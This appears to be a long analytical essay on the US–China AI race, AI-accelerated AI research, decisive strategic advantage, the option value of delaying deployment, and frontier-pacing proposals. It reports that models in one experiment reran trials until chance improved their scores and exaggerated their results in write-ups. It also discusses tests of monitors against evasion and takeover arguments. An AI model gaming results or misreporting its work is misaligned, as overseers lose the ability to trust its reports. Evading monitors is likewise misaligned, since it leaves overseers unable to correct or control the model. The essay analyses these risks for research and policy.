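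Nobody knows how much progress would be decisive. If ten years' worth were decisive, a country whose research ran at twice the normal speed would need a five-year lead. The calculation counts only progress in AI. Building factories, testing weapons and training soldiers also take time, and faster AI research doesn't shorten that time by the same factor.

### How far ahead are American models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

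Other measures compare scores, and by these the gap looks small. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3% by October. These figures can't go into the calculation above, because a 3% difference could take weeks or years to close.

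Estimates in months also depend on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) works out several estimates for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

| Question | Index | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago did American models reach Kimi K3's level? | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| How long ago did American models reach Kimi K3's level? | Epoch | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
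| How long after Anthropic's Mythos Preview will a Chinese company match it? | Epoch | 8.6 to 8.8 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well, and unlike Epoch's index, it doesn't account for how hard each test is. The last row is the most relevant to a race because it measures how long the leader can work before the rival catches up, but it is a forecast. All three rows leave out models that companies use privately. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

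### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports their main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier speed when they include other companies' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the tests. Across that range, a four-month lead would equal 4.4 to 11.6 months of progress at the earlier speed.

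The idea of self-accelerating research could have failed this test. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.) Anthropic had also set a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires that progress run at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it.

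Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so readers have METR's independent opinion but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

Cotra estimates that for AI to double the pace of AI progress, it must speed up researchers' work by much more than two times. Models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress, then doubling the total without extra computing power requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra's rough figure is ten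 times, after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find.

The factor of two is the right one for calculating the value of a lead, because it describes how fast the models improve. Using ten in the formula would turn a four-month lead into more than three years of progress, but METR's estimate supports only eight months.

Speeding up research thirtyfold would probably require AI to do nearly all of it alone. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, and each step had to wait for the one before, research could run at most ten times faster, however fast the AI was. A thirtyfold speedup would require the human share to fall to about 3%.

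AI is still far from automating AI R&D. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much it slowed down training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better but still didn't match the human method, even though it had probably learned that method in training.

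METR has found similar weaknesses in judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own everyday work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

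These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments while people choose the ideas and check the results. But the failures are evidence against the claim that research at thirty times the normal speed has begun. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the experiment. If a model matched a human invention it hadn't seen, without cheating, that would be strong evidence in the other direction.

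Estimates of what happens next are less secure. Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That prediction has a date, so it can be checked. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI say the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments. One of those assumptions concerns how far extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of computing power. A company could test it by varying the number of researchers and the amount of computing power across similar teams and comparing their results.

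### Is the lead growing?

A lead can become more important without getting longer. According to the analysis of Kimi K3, AI's time horizon for software tasks doubles about every four months. A model four months behind can therefore handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one nearly nine months behind can handle tasks less than a quarter as long. If the doubling time shrank to two months, the same four-month lead would mean a fourfold difference in task length.

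In the same analysis, Anthropic's models gain 25 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, both Chinese companies. But OpenAI's models also gain only about 14, so this is better evidence that Anthropic is increasing its lead than that the United States is. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would move ahead in late 2027 if the trend continued.

The forecasts can be checked soon. The central forecasts are that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index by 23 December 2026 and Z.ai will match it by 31 December, with ranges that run to February and April 2027 respectively. If neither has done so by the middle of 2027, the lead is probably growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

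*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, uses simulations to examine whether a lead in AI would last. Two patterns appear across a wide range of assumptions. In one, rivals catch up as technology spreads and the leader struggles to invest its gains quickly. In the other, even a modest lead compounds into extreme economic dominance. This can happen without AI improving itself, for example if the leader's customers generate data that improve its models, or its profits pay for data centers that rivals can't afford. The simulations don't establish which pattern the real economy follows, but they identify what to measure, such as how quickly techniques spread and how much of its AI income the leader reinvests. They also suggest that a rival gains much more by acting early, while the gap is small.

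### From better AI to power over other countries

Sceptics in security studies accept that AI will matter to armies but doubt that it will let one country dominate the rest. Weapons expected to be decisive have often turned out not to be. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany launched its first equivalent two years later. Between the world wars, many theorists expected fleets of bombers to win wars quickly by breaking civilians' morale, but years of bombing did not break it in Britain or Germany.

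Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim that AI would give one actor a decisive advantage. Only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949, but this monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. A four-month lead in AI would amount to four years of ordinary progress only if research ran at twelve times its normal speed. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that the United States had few bombs at first and never tried to use its monopoly to rule the world. Technology has been decisive in other cases, as when European armies with machine guns conquered much of Africa, but those armies were decades ahead.

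Mateusz adds that overwhelming power often fails to produce obedience. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to establish the government it wanted in all three. This is a good objection to the hope that AI will let America spread its values with acceptable losses, but a weaker objection to the fear of a conqueror who doesn't care about losses.

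Armies also have to learn how to use new technology. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as the technology. If a military takes three years to adopt a new system, its rival may have an equivalent model long before that system reaches the field. An observer could measure the time between a new model's release and its routine use by armed forces.

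Nuclear retaliation is the most serious obstacle. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, lists reasons why even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome it. Countries can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile, for example with swarms of tiny drones, could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attack has an independent 99% chance of disabling each. The chance that it disables all of them is only 5% (0.99 to the 300th power). If the chance for each warhead is 99.9%, the chance of disabling all of them is 74%. The attacker therefore needs extremely high reliability, unless a single flaw in the command system would disable every warhead at once.

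Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive technology in more hands.

Rivals could also try to stop the leader before it gains a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or reliably tell when the other had gone far enough to justify an attack. If so, there is one less obstacle to a decisive advantage, and the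 sceptical case depends more on retaliation and copying.

### Riding out the race

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race for powerful AI, driven by the expectation that the winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would itself endanger the United States. They propose a strategy that doesn't depend on who gets powerful AI first and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

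During the Cold War, missile submarines and hardened silos made the nuclear rivalry more stable because neither side could disarm the other with a surprise attack. Similarly, a country that could withstand a first attack by a rival's AI would have less reason to panic about falling a few months behind. Building this resilience is useful under a wide range of beliefs about AI, but it assumes that the attack is survivable. If a rival could jump ten years ahead in four months and disable all of a country's defences, resilience would not be enough. Governments can test whether it works against a smaller lead by running exercises in which an attacker with the newest AI faces defenders whose models are nine months old.

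Officials' beliefs about the advantage affect their choices before anyone has confirmed that it exists. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that in an exercise about a race to AGI, participants' views on the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous.

### A partial test in hacking

People who expect AI to give one actor a decisive advantage have a strong reply to the historical examples. Britain's rivals only had to catch up with battleships that improved at the speed of human engineering, whereas AI already helps to build its successors. Old weapons are therefore a poor guide to how long AI's advantages will last. This reply doesn't show that the advantages will be decisive, but it does shift attention to areas where AI is already catching up with human defenders.

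Hacking and codebreaking are two of them. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In July, Anthropic announced that its model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and took 60 hours and about $100,000.

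America's lead in AI extends to hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than the newest American models.

These results are strong evidence against the view that AI adds little to an attacker's abilities. They are much less useful for telling a decisive advantage from an ordinary arms race, because we would expect better hacking in either case. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. A government that found such a weakness might keep it secret, and its advantage would then depend on how long its rivals took to find it with their own AI. It would be evidence of a decisive advantage if the leader's AI repeatedly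 broke isolated and actively defended systems faster than defenders with slightly older models could repair them.

### Grading *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay contains enough predictions with dates for people to grade it. A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after the essay came out, covers eight of them.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
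| Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open models fade and American companies keep a durable advantage | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI research accelerates explosively between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
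| Superintelligence brings a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The essay deserves credit for its three successes, but they are closely related, since investment buys the computing power that improves the models. They support the claim that AI is advancing quickly. They provide almost no evidence about whether a government could use AI to gain control over a nuclear-armed rival, and the essay relies on that claim to justify racing.

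The failed prediction is about whether rivals can copy the leader's technology. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their models and methods like state secrets so that America's lead would last. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and since January 2026 the best of these have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. Secrecy may therefore delay rivals by some months without denying them the technology. Critics of the verdict correctly reply that the very best models are still closed. They also argue that a gap of several months is large enough to sustain an arms race. Under the scorecard, a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question.

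### The weapon nobody has described

Aschenbrenner's last two predictions have dates, so people can eventually check them. Other proponents predict only that a superintelligence will some day invent a weapon that no defence can stop. If a sceptic mentions missile submarines or isolated command systems, they can reply that a superintelligence would find the submarines and break into the systems. They specify neither the weapon nor the abilities of the AI that invents it, so they can explain any failed attempt by saying that the AI was not yet intelligent enough.

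Believers could make the claim that AI will give one actor a decisive strategic advantage testable by naming a mechanism and a date, for example that by 2035 AI will let one navy continuously track all of another's submarines. A navy could test that in exercises against its own submarines, and physicists could work out which signals a sensor would have to detect and at what distance. Without such details, evidence that submarines can still evade detection would not count against the claim. A sceptic's assurance that some defence will always turn up, whatever AI invents, is unfalsifiable for the same reason.

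## When does keeping options open justify delay?

Uncertainty about AI can be a reason to wait, though a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage also has a reason to hurry. When a choice can't be undone and people will soon know more about it, postponing it has what economists call option value. This argument appeals to people who want to slow AI down because they don't have to show that AI is dangerous, only that they might learn whether it is. Its strength depends on what they expect to learn and what they would do about it.

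### A forest and a widget factory

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked when to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Someone who leaves an old forest standing can still cut it down later, after learning more about its value. Cutting it down now gives up that chance, because the old forest can't be brought back. A comparison of average benefits leaves out this loss, which matters even to someone who doesn't mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

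Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, a firm that builds now expects a profit of $600. A firm that waits a year builds only if the price has risen, and its expected profit in today's money is $773. Waiting leaves the firm slightly worse off if the price rises, because it misses a year of sales, but the $400 loss it avoids if the price falls more than makes up for that.

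### A test before deployment

Suppose a company has an AI system that is safe with probability 0.9 and dangerous with probability 0.1. Deploying a safe system gives +100 and deploying a dangerous one gives −500, so deploying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting one period shrinks every payoff by 10%, so if the company learns nothing in that time, waiting is worth only 36.

Now suppose the company uses the period to test the system. A safe system always passes, and a dangerous one fails with probability q. The company scraps any system that fails, for a payoff of 0.

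value of waiting = 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 × (1 − q)) = 36 + 45q

Waiting is the better choice when q is above 4/45, or about 0.09, so even a test that misses nine in ten dangerous systems is just good enough. The threshold is this low only because the example's assumptions favor waiting.

| Change to the example | Waiting wins if the test catches more than |
|---|---|
| None | 9% of dangerous systems |
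| The company ignores half of the alarms | 18% |
| The test also condemns one safe system in ten | 27% |
| Waiting shrinks payoffs by 30% | 34% |
| The company can withdraw a dangerous system early, so the loss is 100 instead of 500 | 89% |

Whether to delay a release depends most on whether it can be reversed. A company that can withdraw a bad system before it does most of its harm might as well deploy it and watch, unless the test it would wait for is excellent. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger before a company releases a model's weights than before it opens a chatbot to subscribers.

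### How "wait and learn" becomes "never"

Let the loss from a dangerous system be L instead of 500. Once a system has passed the test, deploying it is worthwhile only if 0.9 × 100 is more than 0.1 × L × (1 − q), which means

q > 1 − 900/L

Developers can estimate q by planting flaws in copies of a system and counting how many the testers find. Testers who catch only 90% of such flaws have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a run of 29 is reasonable evidence that a team catches more than 90%.

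| Loss L | q must be above | Planted flaws the testers must catch in a row to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 |
| 9,000 | 90% | 29 |
| 90,000 | 99% | 299 |
| 900,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Even these runs prove less than they seem to, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

As L grows without limit, the required q approaches 100%, which no number of successes could establish. Someone who puts no ceiling on the loss may say they are waiting to learn more, but no test result would lead them to deploy, so they are in effect arguing for a permanent ban. A ban may be right, but they need to defend it on grounds other than option value.

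Optimists can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a safe system is so valuable that no safety test seems worth the delay. Waiting one period forgoes, in expectation, 9% of a safe system's value. With the loss still at 500, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for once that value passes about 556.

### Two economic models

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which many sectors decide when to adopt a fast-growing technology that might cause a disaster. Sectors that have adopted it can't always switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. If the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains,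 faster growth is a reason for slower adoption.

The model assumes that years without trouble are evidence that a technology is safe. They are if a dangerous technology would cause trouble early. But if a dangerous AI would behave well until it had spread through the economy, early years without trouble are equally likely whether or not the AI is dangerous, so slow adoption teaches people nothing about that danger.

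Charles Jones left learning out of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which asks how long a society should run an AI that raises growth but might kill everyone. In one version, consumption grows by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. People should stop running the AI once they value a year of life at more than 10 years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones starts this value at 6 years' consumption, and it rises as people get richer because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

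If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), they should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. Both cases assume the same facts about AI, so someone who quotes either result as the economist's verdict on AI is mostly quoting an assumption about how much people enjoy getting richer. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk also rises greatly if AI lowers death rates.

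### The cost of delay for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom counts these deaths as a harm of waiting and compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

His simplest model gave a break-even risk of 97%. Critics have pointed out that its formula treats a 97% chance that everybody dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. Few people would accept the second, even if the survivors lived for 1,400 years.

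The later models allow for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than roughly the share of people who would die that year. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year. On that assumption, the best delays for a launch that would now have a 50% chance of killing everyone are as follows.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best delay | Risk at launch |
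|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch, as Bostrom also reports, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow, and most of the safety gains come early if it is fast.

Bostrom's assumed death rate of 1 in 40 a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk, and research is lowering that risk by about one percentage point a year. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting is justified only if the risk falls by about 2.2 points a year, so people should launch at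 once. At the actual rate, a fall of about 0.6 points is enough, so they should wait.

The choice of whose lives to count makes an even larger difference. Bostrom counts only people now alive, and he cautions that other important factors would affect which timeline is best all things considered. His 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and delay lowers the risk of extinction. He also summarises a model by Binder (2021), in which people launch once the yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is 0.1%, the same 10% launch risk, falling by a tenth of its current level each year, justifies waiting about 22 years, by which time it is just under 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble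 for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. The term "accelerationist" fits Bostrom's simple models better than his more elaborate ones. In the elaborate models, researchers progress fastest in the weeks and months after they get a finished system to study, so the best policy is often to hurry until the system exists and then pause before deploying it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause usually lasts months or a few years, but it could reasonably last much longer if medicine improved first. For example, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to see it.

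One of the models includes safety tests and is a true case of option value. The system's risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first, with an average of 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Passing one test lowers the average to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to about 12%, before counting any improvement in the system itself. Failing the first test raises the average to 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and late if they don't, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

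### Who will hold the option?

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum applied that last condition when discussing whether preventing extinction is good because it leaves later generations free to decide what to do with the future. They objected that the option is worth least when people most need it, because a future that is going badly is probably one in which the people in power choose badly.

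The same objection applies to AI companies. In the example above, the test goes off only when the system is dangerous, so only the company's behavior in that case matters. Suppose companies heed warnings 80% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when a system is dangerous, because dangerous systems tend to come from careless companies in a hurry. With a test that catches half of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 36 + 45 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 38, and deploying now would have been better. The better conclusion is that a delay needs someone other than the company to enforce the result, not that careless companies ought to deploy.

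In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. This timing is a good reason to want outsiders to judge when a delay should end, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Those outsiders would need more evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research than the company let METR publish.

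### What to do with the extra time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive in question, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the case for pausing AI always depended on what people would do with the extra time. In his view, those who called for a pause in 2023 had no good use for it. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

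Two months earlier, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, had more modestly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, because society "may need the option to buy time". Developing the tools doesn't commit anyone to use them, so this is the easiest of the proposals to justify by option value. The effort is worth funding even if the chance of needing a slowdown is fairly small, provided the tools aren't easy to abuse.

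Any actual limit must be set on something measurable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits for this score, known as perplexity or loss, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Such a limit is close to textbook option value, because it would be lifted in response to a finding.

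Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models earn rewards for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

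According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also worries that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misbehavior. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), the forecasters Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover support limiting perplexity as a start, if a reasonable third party enforces the limit, even though it can be cheated. In their comical example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They are more worried about overhang, the progress that companies make during a slowdown but don't use until it ends.

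Suppose a limit holds models at their present level for six months, and companies then advance at three times the normal speed until they are back on the old trend. The level originally due at month 3 arrives at month 7, four months late. Models catch up by month 9, and later levels arrive when they would have without the limit. The limit gives the world more time at the lower levels, but then three months in which it has to adapt three times as fast. Larsen and colleagues argue that this is worse than no limit only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. They would also restrict the discovery of better algorithms, so that less progress builds up while the limit is in force.

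### When waiting closes options

Waiting has option value only if the choice will still be available afterward, and it may not be if a rival moves first. Suppose a rival's system is dangerous 30% of the time instead of 10%, so that its deployment is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500, or −80. With a test that catches half of dangerous systems, the careful company's wait is worth 58.5 if no rival moves. Waiting then beats deploying now only if the chance that the rival deploys during the wait is below about 13%.

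This calculation assumes that the careful company would stop the rival by deploying first. If the rival would deploy its own system regardless, the company can't avoid that danger by hurrying. People who argue for speed often state the danger from rivals carefully but leave this assumption unstated, though it needs evidence too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants progress slow enough to be safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back.

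We can check that claim against the size of the lead. Epoch AI put the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it, which could use up about 7% of such a lead. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which could use up 28% to 42%. These are upper limits, since companies can keep using their older models for this research in the meantime. But a law that imposed the wait on every new model could use up the whole lead within a few generations, unless Chinese companies slowed down too or export controls widened the gap.

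A pause can close options in other ways. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, several of which concern the ability to pause again. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs. Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, or let a temporary measure become a permanent ban. None of these is certain, and most would produce observable evidence. For example, if researchers and data centers moved abroad soon after one country passed a limit, its government would have good evidence that the pause was failing.

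### What finding would end the delay?

Anyone who proposes a delay to keep options open should be able to say what people will learn, by when, and which finding would end the delay. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait has a clear end, but as worded it expires whatever anyone finds in that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the wait is too short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he reckons that the promise lowers the speed to about 85. If there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability, as he imagines, the waits would add 12 weeks at most. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment, which is a fair description if Anthropic reports what it learned.

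Pachocki's limit has the opposite weakness. It would end with a finding, but it needs a named milestone and a date for reviewing progress. Without them, companies could declare success at any time and critics could refuse to recognise it indefinitely. Outsiders would also need to see whether anyone was using the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Data on computing power would be especially useful, because a company that slowed model development without moving resources into safety would learn little from the delay.

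A complete proposal might have a company agree not to use a new model for AI research for up to 90 days while an outside team trains copies of the model to evade monitoring in 29 different ways. If the company's monitors catch all 29, the delay ends at once. If they miss any, the company has another 90 days to improve the monitors, which are then tested against 29 new evasion methods. If the monitors are catching no more after a year than they did at the start, the company can no longer justify the delay by what it is learning. It would then have to argue for a ban on such models, change its methods, or deploy and accept the risk.

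Someone who wants to deploy now because waiting will teach us nothing is making a prediction, and one round of such tests could prove it wrong. Opponents of delay should therefore also say in advance how many missed tricks would persuade them to wait.

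## Can the case for AI catastrophe be tested, and can the case against it?

Experiments on today's models can justify ending a delay only if their results carry over to far more capable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt the results will. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

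The argument starts from the fact that developers don't write an AI model's goals. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the model does well on the tasks its developers set. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which shaped people to pass on their genes but left them with a taste for ice cream and the ability to invent birth control. They expect training to produce AIs whose drives match the developers' wishes in ordinary conditions but depart from them in new ones. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would kill us as a side effect of pursuing them, and that we would get no second attempt.

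### Knowing the end but not the way there

Critics ask how anyone can be sure of catastrophe without knowing what events would lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the chess program Stockfish in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from their book's online supplement. Predicting Stockfish's moves would take a player as good as Stockfish, but anybody can predict that it will win. A third of the book tells how a fictional AI called Sable takes over, and *Resources for Part II* explains that this story "isn't a prediction". They argue that many different series of events can lead to the same outcome.

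Some endpoints are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Chemists can often say which compounds a reaction will leave behind, even though the unstable ones that form along the way are hard to detect. Similarly, an atom with a half-life of a minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, but nobody can say exactly when.

In such cases people know what outcome the process tends toward, usually because they have seen it happen before. Stockfish is known to be designed to win, the rules of chess define a win, and its rating comes from a long record of games. Under the standard rating formula, a player 800 points ahead should score about 99%. Yudkowsky made part of this point in an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He could predict that Garry Kasparov would beat a weaker player because he understood Kasparov's goal. A vast number of possible final positions would have proved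 that prediction wrong.

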